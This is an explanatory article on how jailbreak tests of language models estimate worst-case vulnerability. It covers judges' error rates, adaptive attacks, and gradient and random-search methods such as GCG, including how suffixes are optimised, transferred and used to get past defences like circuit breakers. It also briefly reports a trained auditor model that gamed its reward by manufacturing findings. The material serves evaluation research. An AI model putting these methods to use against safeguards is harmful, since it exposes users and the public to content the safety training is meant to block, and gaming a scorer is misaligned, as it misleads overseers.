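# Gradient search, language-model search, reinforcement-learned attackers and human red-teamers as estimates of a language model's worst-case vulnerability

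## What an attack on a fixed model measures

A large language model is a program that continues a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words). It computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, and repeats. A model trained only to do this on internet text makes a poor assistant, because it often ignores instructions and reproduces the abuse and bias in its training data. Developers therefore train it further. Instruction tuning trains it on tasks phrased as instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and developers adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the kinds of answers people preferred more likely. Safety training is the part of this further training meant to make the model refuse certain requests.

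Safety training works most of the time. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets the model to give help it was trained to refuse. Early jailbreaks of ChatGPT were simple. For example, users posed as researchers on the harms of language models and asked for samples of what a model should never say (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*). In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. Someone plants text in material the model will read, such as an email that an assistant opens for its user, and the text makes the model act against the user's wishes, for instance by forwarding private messages to a stranger.

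Developers and outside researchers test for both by attacking the model. They keep a finished model's weights fixed during the test, list forbidden behaviours, and set an attacker, either a person or a program, to look for inputs that produce them. The system under attack, called the target, may be a bare model or a model wrapped in filters. The result is usually a single figure, the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the attacker got the forbidden behaviour within a stated number of attempts. This figure depends on the attacker and the number of attempts as well as on the target.

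### The worst case and the lower bound

Take one forbidden behaviour. Because a language model normally picks its tokens at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, the same input can bring a refusal at one moment and compliance the next. Let s(x) be the probability that the target misbehaves on x, where x may be a single message or a whole conversation. Let X be the set of inputs that the threat model allows, a threat model being a statement of what the attacker may see, change and spend. The quantity that a safety test is after is the worst case:

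V = max s(x), over all x in X.

An attacker A searches X and returns some input x_A. Since x_A is one of the inputs over which V is the maximum, it follows at once that

V ≥ s(x_A).

A successful attack establishes only a lower bound on the target's vulnerability, provided that the target's answer was judged correctly. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) worked out the same relation for image classifiers in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. An ordinary test set gives an unbiased estimate of a model's average error, which can be too high or too low, whereas a measurement made with an attacker can only underestimate the true risk. They used the term "obscurity" for the difference between the true risk and the risk that a particular attacker demonstrates.

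Suppose one attacker finds an input with s = 0.3 and another finds one with s = 0.6. Both values are valid lower bounds on V, and 0.6 is tighter because it is closer to V. Averaging the two or reporting 0.3 out of caution would make no sense.

We can't tell from the attacker's log how far V lies above 0.6, because the log contains values of s only for the inputs the attacker tried, a tiny fraction of those possible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 different strings of just twenty tokens. For small networks, the maximum can sometimes be computed. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, rewrote a network's arithmetic as a set of constraints and used an optimisation solver that, given enough time, returns either a small alteration of the image that fools the network or a proof that none exists. For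 one classifier of handwritten digits, they found that small alterations could fool it on exactly 4.38% of the test images, and they proved that none could on the rest. Across the networks they compared, the exact method also found more failures than a strong gradient attack did. But the method needs a bounded set of inputs and a precise definition of an error, and a jailbreak test has neither.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

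If an attack fails, the inequality becomes V ≥ 0, which was already known. Carlini and colleagues illustrated this point with an experiment. They first ran two text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, against Vicuna, a chat model tuned to avoid toxic output. The attacks could change up to thirty tokens. Their success rate never rose above 8%, which could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak.

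To find out which, the researchers built test problems whose solutions they already had. They tried short inputs to the small model GPT-2 by brute force until they found some that produced a next token seen for only about one input in a million. Then they ran the two attacks on the same search space. ARCA found a solution in 11.1% of cases and GBDA in 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to vary, the figures rose only to 30.6% and 9.5%. Because the attacks missed most of the solutions on an easy model, their failure on a harder one cannot show that it is robust.

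The same team then attacked models that accept pictures as well as text, including one built on Vicuna. Images optimised pixel by pixel drew toxic output from every model in 100% of trials. This leaves open whether text alone could do the same, because allowing pictures enlarges X and may raise V. The researchers conjectured that a better text attack would also succeed.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical test with 100 forbidden requests, the target always picks its most likely token, so s(x) is either 0 or 1. A tester replaying a file of old jailbreak prompts succeeds on 4 requests, a search program succeeds on 35, and a team of people succeeds on 60. The program's 35 include 15 that the team missed. The program or the team also succeeded on each of the 4 requests that the old prompts broke.

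At least 75 of the 100 requests therefore have a working jailbreak. The right way to combine attackers is to take the best result on each request and then average over the requests. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends this for attacks on image models. The human attackers' lower bound is tighter than the program's on this target, and the combined bound is tighter than either. A tester with only the file of old prompts would have reported 4%, which is a correct lower bound but far too low to be a useful estimate.

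These attackers failed on the other 25 requests, but a fourth attacker might break all of them, so the failures don't show that those requests are safe. The example also doesn't show that people are generally better attackers than programs, because it leaves out how long each side worked. The most tempting mistake is to compare models using such results. If the same program breaks only 20 requests on a second model, that model may be safer, or it may just be harder for this program to attack but still easy for a person.

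Because of randomness, the same input can succeed on one attempt and fail on another. If an input works 2% of the time and the attacker may send it 100 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. So a success rate means little without the number of attempts, and a single success shows only that s(x_A) is above zero. To estimate s(x_A), the tester has to send the same input many times and count the successes.

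### What the attacker can see

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the target's weights, can observe its internal states, and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change the output. The other two levels are forms of black-box access, in which the attacker can send any input but cannot compute gradients. It gets back either the probabilities of the possible outputs or only the finished text. Outsiders usually get only text, because the most capable models are proprietary.

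V is the same at all three levels of access if the set of allowed inputs is the same. Access affects how easily an attacker finds the bad inputs. An attacker with the weights can ignore them and work from the text alone, so it should do at least as well as an attacker without them. When it does worse, Athalye and colleagues treat that as a sign that something is wrong with the gradient search. By that rule, something seems wrong with gradient attacks on language models, since Nasr and colleagues report that skilled people typing messages routinely outperform automated attacks, including gradient attacks.

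Both groups also set no artificial limit on the attacker's computing power. If an attack on one defence takes one second and an equally successful attack on another takes ten seconds, the second defence is no more robust than the first. This is the right convention for estimating V, although a company that wants to know what an ordinary criminal could afford will also care about cost.

### The loop that attackers share

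Nasr and colleagues describe gradient search, search by a language model, reinforcement learning and human red-teaming (people attacking a system to test it) as one loop with the steps propose, score, select and update, though the four methods look very different in practice.

| Attacker | Propose | Score | Select | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Use gradients to suggest token swaps | Loss, or probability of an unsafe continuation | Keep the most promising swaps | Put them into the prompt and repeat |
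| Search by a language model | Have a model write or mutate prompts | Ratings from a judge, sometimes with written comments | Keep the high scorers | Refresh the pool of prompts on which the next ones build |
| Reinforcement learning | Sample prompts from an attacker model | Reward computed from the target's response | Favour prompts with high reward | Change the attacker model's weights |
| Human red-teamer | Write or edit a prompt by hand | Read the answer, or use an automatic judge | Pursue the promising attempts | Revise the strategy |

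How well an attacker does depends a good deal on how its attempts are scored. If every attempt gets a flat refusal and a score of zero, the attacker can't tell which attempts came closer to succeeding. A gradient search can use a rise in the probability of the target response from one in a million to one in a thousand, long before the model produces any harmful text. A human red-teamer can get similar feedback from the wording of a refusal.

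In a static attack, the tester replays a prompt that has already worked, usually against an older model, without changing it. In an adaptive attack, someone who knows the defence designs a search to get around it and runs that search against the actual target. Athalye and colleagues add that the attacker must start after the defender has finished. If the defender then patches the system, the attacker gets another turn. The order matters because the attacker needs only one working input to disprove a claim of robustness, while the defender has to show that no such input exists.

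### The lesson from image classifiers

Researchers learned the difference between static and adaptive testing the hard way, on programs that label pictures. An adversarial example, in that field, is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no change and the classifier gets it wrong. A typical threat model lets each pixel move by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, starts from the original image or a random point near it and repeats one step:

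x_{i+1} = Proj(x_i + α · g)

Here g is the direction in which the classifier's error grows fastest, α is the step size, and Proj returns the image to the permitted range if the step takes it outside.

Defences against such attacks appeared quickly, but most were soon broken. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed detectors in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers in those years commonly tested their defences only against static and fairly weak attacks. Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from a leading conference, ICLR 2018, and found that seven depended on what they called obfuscated gradients. These defences disrupted the signal that gradient attacks use to find harmful images, but did not remove the images themselves.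 New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other in part.

One of the six resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers attacked it using a small fixed set of resizing patterns, measured 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws of the pattern, which reduced accuracy to zero. Uesato and colleagues reached similar results without exact gradients, by making small random changes to the image and measuring how the output changed. Their attack reduced a denoising defence's accuracy from 75% to 0%.

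Researchers then began to test their defences adaptively, but this helped less than one would hope. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen of the newer defences they examined, even though nearly all of them came with an adaptive evaluation. Often the researchers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

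In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) came close to automating robustness evaluation. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks and leaves the user no settings to tune. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower accuracy than originally reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, which is compatible with Tramèr and colleagues' view that some defences need an attack built by hand. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of image models, adopted AutoAttack as its standard test, but its maintainers still invite adaptive attacks on models whose AutoAttack accuracy looks too high.

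For images, then, gradient attacks mostly settled how to measure vulnerability. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) even write, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, that automated attacks on images outperformed humans and consistently found the worst case. Image classifiers are still vulnerable, though. The main defence that has held up is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks during training and teach the model to withstand them. An early version kept its 47% accuracy under the attacks of Athalye and colleagues, but the method scales poorly to large models and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures.

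Most of what makes gradient attacks efficient on images is missing for text. The gradient predicts the effect of tiny changes well, such as a slight change to a pixel, but swapping one token for another is a large jump whose effect may bear little relation to the prediction. An image attack searches only a small permitted range around the original image, whereas a jailbreak can be any text. There is also no exact mathematical definition of a "harmful answer", as there is for misclassification, so gradient attacks on text maximise a proxy, such as the probability that the answer opens with an agreeable phrase. A model can open that way and then say nothing useful. Text attacks also require much more computation. The gradient attack at the core of AutoAttack takes 100 iterations per run, each with one forward and one backward pass through the network. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the best-known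 gradient attack on language models, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce one suffix of twenty tokens.

Faced with this, many researchers proposing defences for language models went back to replaying fixed lists of old prompts, or ran a generic attack on a small budget. Nasr and colleagues consider testing worse now than it was for image models a decade earlier. Their own adaptive attacks broke twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) observe in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* that jailbreak testing still has no equivalent of AutoAttack. They require any candidate's results to keep improving as the tester spends more computation, because an attack that levels off early may have reached its own limit rather than the target's.

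## How success is judged and when the lower bound fails

The inequality V ≥ s(x_A) requires that the target really misbehaved on x_A, that the threat model allows x_A, and that the attack still works on fresh samples. If any of these conditions fails, the reported success rate can be higher than the true worst case.

The first condition depends on the judge, the person or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Missing a real jailbreak makes the lower bound looser but still valid, whereas counting a failed attempt as a success may mean the figure is no longer a lower bound. The false-positive rate, the share of failed attempts that the judge counts as successes, is therefore the most important number to check.

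### Judges and their error rates

The earliest automatic judges counted an answer as a success if it did not open with a refusal phrase from a fixed list (Mu, 2026, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*). Other researchers borrowed moderation classifiers, which detect harmful language, but these can flag toxic answers that help no one and miss dangerous instructions written in neutral prose. Newer judges are either classifiers trained to judge whether an attack succeeded or general language models that follow written grading instructions.

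*HarmBench* (2024), a widely used set of harmful requests with a standard scoring procedure, compared several judges on about 600 answers that people had labelled. Refusal matching matched the human labels on 69.9% of answers, GPT-4 with a grading prompt on 88.4%, and HarmBench's own trained classifier on 93.2%. In another test, refusal matching correctly graded only 28.2% of harmless paragraphs from an unrelated dataset, because it counts text without a refusal as a successful attack.

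Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had five people rate 1,361 answers on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. On average, refusal matching scored the answers 0.48 too high. Their own judge, a language model with a rubric, was off by only 0.01. It computes

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer that does not refuse but contains nothing specific or convincing scores zero.

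Audits from 2026 are less reassuring. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked a panel of three automatic evaluators on answers from recent frontier models. *ATTCK-R* (2026) checked a judge that also guides its attacker. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) retested the HarmBench classifier alongside three small open language models.

| Judge | Labelled answers | Failed attempts called successes | Real jailbreaks missed |
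|---|---|---|---|
| Three-evaluator panel (*AI Security Leaderboard*) | 600 | 2.3% | 23.6% |
| Language model (*ATTCK-R*) | 279 | about 12% | about 15% |
| HarmBench classifier (Gao) | 596 | about 16% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with a short rubric (Gao) | 596 | about 1% | 94% |

The rows come from different sets of answers, so they can't be used to rank the judges. Gao did not tune the grading prompt, and larger models may do much better than the one in the last row. Still, the spread is wide enough that a success rate is hard to interpret without its judge's error rates.

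More structured grading seems to help. Mu tested five judging methods using the same language model. The most accurate, JADES, splits each request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attempts as successes on one dataset and 3.9% on another. A method that asked for a single overall verdict did far worse. More than a third of the successes it reported on the second dataset were false. The team that built JADES also created the first dataset, but JADES was also the most accurate on the second, which the team did not create.

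Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula that connects these errors to the reported figure. If α is the true success rate with one attempt per request, the expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge detects and FPR is its false-positive rate. For the three-evaluator panel, TPR is 0.764 and FPR is 0.023. If half of the attempts really succeed, the panel reports about 39%, which is too low. If only 2% succeed, it reports 3.8%, and most of those successes are false. The panel overstates any true rate below about 9%, which is where a well-defended model is likely to be.

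The same formula shows why using one judge for every model isn't enough. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each model's answers.

All these comparisons use human judgments as the standard, but people also disagree. The two PhD students who labelled answers for *ATTCK-R* reached a kappa of 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In Gao's audit, two annotators differed on 5 of 80 answers. In two of those five, a refusal sentence before the harmful text had misled one annotator.

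### Empty jailbreaks

In an empty jailbreak, the model complies but its answer is useless. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and reportedly worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. GPT-4 responded, but mostly with vague or incoherent text.

Researchers suspected that jailbreaks damage a model's abilities as well as its refusals. To separate the two effects, they tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. Since Dolphin answers forbidden requests anyway, a lower score must come from worse answers. The jailbreaks that were best at getting ordinary models to respond tended to lower Dolphin's scores and GPT-4o's marks on harmless exam questions.

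Most of the 37 jailbreaks were weak individually, but the models were still highly vulnerable in the worst case. When Souly and colleagues took the best jailbreak for each request, the average score was at least 0.95 on all three safety-trained models they tested.

Whether a jailbreak that produces no useful help counts as a success depends on what the tester wants to bound. *HarmBench* counts a clear attempt at the harmful task even if the resulting code has errors, because it aims to measure safety training separately from ability. This gives a lower bound on how often the model can be made to try, but not on how often it gives useful help. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets a stricter standard in its 2026 draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. A jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools gets the lowest grade, "informational", and output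 that only an expert could sort into good and bad also counts for less.

A model that answers a supposedly forbidden request has not necessarily misbehaved, because the request may also be acceptable under the model's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 such requests and found that some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. They judged only one of the ten requests under "political activities" to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy.

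### How repeated attempts multiply errors

Suppose the target never misbehaves and the judge has a false-positive rate of f. If the errors are independent, the chance that n attempts produce at least one false success is

1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 1% and n = 160, the chance of at least one false success is about 80%. An attacker that keeps trying until the judge records a success would therefore appear to break four out of five requests on a perfectly safe model. A budget of 160 attempts is realistic, since the reinforcement-learning attacker of Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case. With the 2.3% rate of the three-evaluator panel, the chance rises to about 98%. At a rate of 12%, ten attempts give a 72% chance.

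These figures are probably too pessimistic for a target that gives the same flat refusal every time, because few judges mistake such a refusal for compliance and errors on near-identical answers are not independent. They are more realistic for a target that engages with the request and then deflects.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found the effect in practice. One attack it studied, Best-of-N, randomly changes characters in a request and tries again, up to 10,000 times in this study. On one small model, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful. That correction understates an attack's success if the attack produces several flagged answers to one request, because only one of them has to be harmful. The researchers therefore recommend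 collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

That work's title refers to a more dramatic finding, that judges were right little more often than a coin flip. But the researchers had people label only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged, then balanced the harmful and harmless ones. This removed the plain refusals that judges get right. The result shows that judges are poor at sorting doubtful cases, but it is weak evidence of their accuracy on everything a target produces.

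### Attackers that exploit the scorer

False positives can happen by accident, but they become more frequent when the attacker is optimised against the judge's score. Optimisation favours any attack that raises the score, including those the judge mistakenly counts as successes.

Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in its data. The attacker had to make the model output a target phrase, and its score rose with the probability the model gave to that phrase. In one run, the attacker could choose both the phrase and the surrounding prompt. It repeated a meaningless string of letters and digits fifty times in the prompt and chose the same string as its target phrase. The score was high because language models tend to continue a repetition, so the result was not evidence of how well the defence worked.

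Anthropic researchers Rosu and Wang (2026) ran into the same problem in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded each investigation separately, either for how concerning its findings were or for whether it identified a behaviour they had planted. Both rewards failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Training improved when a judge compared pairs of investigations instead of scoring each alone, and when half of the training targets had no planted behaviour. The second change was necessary to keep false alarms rare. Jailbreak tests could also include targets or requests on which no real success is possible, and count how many the attacker is credited with breaking.

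Attackers trained by reinforcement learning are the most exposed to the judge's errors, since they make many attempts and the score directly changes their weights. Language-model search is less exposed. *HarmBench* points out that two well-known search methods used the same judge to guide the search and to report results, and it forbids attackers from optimising against its test classifier. Gradient search usually doesn't use the judge, but its garbled suffixes can confuse the target, and Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that confused answers produce more false positives. Human red-teamers are the least exposed, because they read the answers and make fewer attempts.

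For an automated attacker, someone else has to do that reading. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited the scoring. Without this check, a high success rate from a trained attacker could mean it had learned to exploit the judge.

### Successes that a program can check

Prompt injection tests on agents, models that act through software tools, can often avoid these problems. In AgentDojo, a simulated office with email, files and chat, the attacker might try to make an agent send a message to a stranger. A program then checks whether the agent did so. The program does not have to judge tone or usefulness, and if its check is correct, false successes do not build up over 160 attempts.

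Even these automatic checks sometimes failed in the human red-teaming contest that Nasr and colleagues ran on AgentDojo, and human judges had to rule on appeals. Appeals tend to correct only successful attacks that were wrongly scored as failures, because competitors have no reason to contest an error in their favor.

A language model can also grade an agent's actions from its logs. In *SynChain* (2026), a study of attacks on computer-using agents, such a judge agreed with people on 96 of 100 logs. All four errors were false positives, which invalidate a lower bound.

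### Inputs outside the threat model

The threat model must allow the input, however the attacker found it. An attack breaks this condition if it changes something that ordinary users can't. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an attack called Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request alone and tries 49 settings for how the model picks its tokens. This is a fair test of an open model that people can run themselves, but it gives no lower bound for a chat website where the company fixes those settings. The same is true of an attack that rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. The StruQ failure has a similar cause, since a real attacker wants a particular harmful action and gains nothing by choosing a phrase that the model is likely to repeat.

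### Picking the best of many noisy results

Even with a perfect judge, an attack can look better than it is because of luck. Suppose a tester has 100 candidate prompts that each work 10% of the time, sends each one ten times, and reports the best. The chance that at least one succeeds four or more times is about 72%, so the tester will often report a success rate of at least 40% for a prompt whose true rate is 10%.

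To avoid overstating a prompt's success rate, a tester can choose the prompt first and then test it on new samples. If it succeeds in about 20 of 200 new attempts, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6% to 15%. The lower end of the interval is the cautious figure to report.

A tester may instead reasonably want to know how often an attacker with n attempts succeeds at least once, but that rate is not comparable with a success rate for single attempts. Generation Exploitation reportedly beat Greedy Coordinate Gradient by 89% to 31% on one model, but Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Generation Exploitation was allowed 392 answers per request and Greedy Coordinate Gradient only one. They also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. With fifty samples per request and high randomness, at least one answer counted as a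 success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model with about fifty attempts, though with a different judge. Any elaborate attack should therefore have to beat simple repetition of the plain request.

Retesting on fresh samples removes luck but not a judge's consistent mistakes. If the judge misclassifies a certain style of answer, it will do so again in the retest. A second judge helps only in part. *HarmBench* provides one classifier for developing attacks and another for the final test. On the same labelled answers, the first made 51 errors and the second made 41, and 26 of these were the same. Changing judges would therefore leave about half of the first classifier's mistakes uncorrected, so a person still needs to read the answers from the retest.

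## Gradient search over tokens

In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would succeed where ARCA and GBDA had failed. The next month, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced a better attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG leaves the forbidden request unchanged and searches for a suffix of about twenty tokens to add after it. The suffix usually looks like gibberish.

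### How the search works

The search needs a number to push down. Zou and colleagues chose the negative log-probability of a compliant opening:

L(x) = −log p(y* | x)

Here x is the whole input, including the suffix, and y* is a fixed phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. The loss is about 13.8 if the model gives this phrase a probability of one in a million, 6.9 at one in a thousand, and zero at certainty. The method assumes that a model that has started to comply will continue. Using a complete harmful answer as the target would tie the search to one wording among many. The word "Sure" alone would be too general, because a suffix that changes the subject and asks for a joke would also produce it.

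To lower the loss, the attacker must decide which token to replace and what to replace it with. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and twenty positions, there are a million possible single swaps, too many to test at every step. GCG estimates the effect of all of them at once. Each token enters the model as a one-hot vector, a list of 50,000 numbers with a 1 in the token's own place and zeros elsewhere. The model multiplies this vector by a table to get the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. Multiplication is smooth, so one can compute how the loss would change if another token's entry rose slightly above zero, even though no real text contains a fraction of a token. For position i this gives a list of slopes g_i, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the estimated effect of replacing token a with token b is

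change in L ≈ g_i[b] − g_i[a]

One step of the search then goes as follows:

1. Compute the slopes for every position in the suffix.
2. Shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative slopes at each position, which makes 5,120 swaps in all.
3. Draw 512 of these swaps at random.
4. Run the model on each of the 512 altered suffixes and compute the exact loss.
5. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss.

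Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps with 512 evaluations each, which gives the 256,000 evaluations mentioned earlier. Nearly all the computation goes into testing candidates, because a backward pass takes only about twice as much computation as a forward pass, and the 500 gradients therefore take less than 1% of the total. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) drops the backward pass and predicts the gradient with a simple linear formula. A rough prediction is enough because the method uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps, then chooses among them by their exact loss.

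GCG differs only slightly from an older method, AutoPrompt, which picks one position in advance and tests replacements there, while GCG draws its candidates from all positions. With the same number of tests, GCG made the chat model Vicuna-7B output an exact harmful string in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. On Llama 2 7B, the figures were 57% and 3%.

Searching separately for each request, Zou and colleagues found a working suffix for 99% of ordinary forbidden requests on Vicuna and 56% on Llama 2. They also searched for a single suffix that would work on 25 requests, adding up the losses and gradients. On Llama 2, this suffix worked on 84% of 100 new requests. The higher rate is surprising because both searches used suffixes of the same length on the same model. The requests were not identical, but the likeliest explanation is that the separate searches missed suffixes that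 existed, which makes the 56% a loose lower bound on Llama 2's vulnerability even though the attacker had the model's weights.

Refusal matching can also inflate success rates from this period. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) used Zou and colleagues' list of about thirty phrases that mark an answer as a refusal.

### Why the bound is often loose

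*GlitchMiner* (2024) attributes the errors of GCG and AutoPrompt to the size of the jump from one token to another, and notes that both methods compensate for poor estimates by testing large batches of candidates.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how poorly the gradient predicts which token swaps will help. They used GCG to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside the small model Gemma 2 2B, a different task from jailbreaking that uses the same search. At points along earlier search runs, they drew new swaps from the 1,024 tokens the gradient ranked highest and noted which ones helped. The helpful swaps were spread almost evenly over those ranks, though the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top, so the gradient carries some information. But when they drew swaps from the model's own predictions instead, they found many helpful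 tokens that the gradient had ranked low.

Repeated runs of the same search can also give very different results. When Cardoso and colleagues started several runs from one prompt, the range of final activations was typically 20% of the strongest activation known from ordinary text. They tested only 32 candidates per step, so the results of a full-sized jailbreak search may vary less.

Even a perfect optimiser would be limited by the loss it minimises. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) describes a GCG suffix that made Gemma 1.1 7B start its response with the desired phrase more than 60% of the time. This was close to ideal by the attack's own measure, yet the model went on to give a harmless answer.

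The suffixes are also easy to spot because they mix languages, punctuation and fragments of words. A filter can reject any message with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. An attacker can add a penalty for improbable text to the loss, but when Cardoso and colleagues tried this on their task, heavier penalties made the search worse on the whole set of features. An attacker who writes ordinary prose doesn't face this trade-off.

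Finally, GCG needs the target's weights. Against a closed model, the attacker has to find a suffix on open models and hope that it transfers. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found a handful of suffixes on Vicuna and a related open model, then tried them on closed models. At least one suffix worked for 87% of requests on GPT-3.5, 47% on GPT-4 and 2% on Claude 2. In one run, the transfer rate rose during the first half of the search and then fell, apparently because the suffix was becoming too specialised to the open models.

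One of the researchers then spent up to thirty seconds rewording each request that had still failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them succeeded. GCG had left the wording of the requests unchanged, so it missed this remaining weakness. Two years later, Nasr and colleagues used gradient search on only one of the twelve defences they attacked.

### Scoring the whole answer

Geisler and colleagues kept GCG's search but changed what it maximises. They let a judge R score complete answers from 0 to 1 and looked for the input with the highest average score:

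J(x) = E[R(y)], where y is an answer sampled from the model given x

If the judge is always right, J(x) equals s(x), the probability that the target misbehaves on x, and its maximum is the worst case V.

The difficulty is to get a gradient, because the answers are random samples. REINFORCE, an old technique from reinforcement learning, solves this with the identity

∇J(x) = E[R(y) · ∇ log p(y | x)]

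The attack scores a few of the model's answers and compares each score with the average of the others. It then changes the suffix to make the more harmful answers more likely and the less harmful ones less likely. At the start, nearly every sample is a refusal, which gives no guidance, so the attack also includes the old compliant opening among the samples. Once the model has produced a harmful answer, the attack keeps it and tries to make it more likely. Keeping the harmful answer raised the success rate from 34% to 56% in a test on Llama 3 8B. Adding the model's most likely answer to the samples raised it to 73%.

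Geisler and colleagues applied the same change to a text version of projected gradient descent (PGD), which lets each position hold a blend of tokens during the search and converts the blend into real tokens.

| Target | GCG, opening phrase | GCG, whole answer | PGD, opening phrase | PGD, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
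| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The GCG gains may be overstated. HarmBench's Llama 2 13B judge both supplied the reward during the search and decided the final success rate, so the search may have exploited its mistakes. The researchers checked randomly chosen successes and found no systematic problem. For PGD, they took the reward from a different HarmBench judge, so those results are a better test. The gains with PGD range from 5 points on Llama 2 to 30 on Gemma 1.1 7B.

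The change mattered most against a defence called circuit breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. Against a Llama 3 8B protected in this way, ordinary GCG succeeded on 2% of requests and the whole-answer version on 23%. The success rate rose to 50% when the search could start from harmful answers the unprotected model had given, but this figure covers only the requests for which such answers existed.

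Geisler and colleagues also replaced the gradient's shortlist with random swaps. Random swaps did worst under each method of choosing the best candidate, so the gradient does help. But when the whole-answer score was used to choose among them, random swaps beat ordinary GCG by a large margin. This suggests that GCG's choice of loss hurt it more than its inaccurate gradient did.

### Searching without gradients

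In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) use random search instead of gradients. The search starts with a suffix of 25 tokens, changes a few neighbouring tokens at random, and keeps the change if the first word of a compliant answer becomes more probable, repeating this up to 10,000 times. The attacker needs only output probabilities, which some companies provided through their APIs at the time.

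The method had two other parts. The first was a long hand-written template, placed before the suffix, that told the model how to answer. The researchers adapted it to some of the targets. The second, which they call self-transfer, was to start the search on harder requests from a suffix that had worked on an easier one. On fifty requests to Llama 2 7B, the template alone succeeded 0% of the time, the template with random search 50%, and all three parts together 100%. An earlier test with GCG had reached 54% on the same model.

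The jump from 50% to 100% came from a better starting point, which is consistent with Cardoso and colleagues' finding that GCG's results depend heavily on where it starts. The method also succeeded on all fifty requests against R2D2, which its developers had trained specifically to withstand GCG. The researchers used a different template for R2D2 because they had noticed that it was very sensitive to examples of the unwanted behaviour in the prompt. Human insight, as well as search, therefore contributed a good deal to these results.

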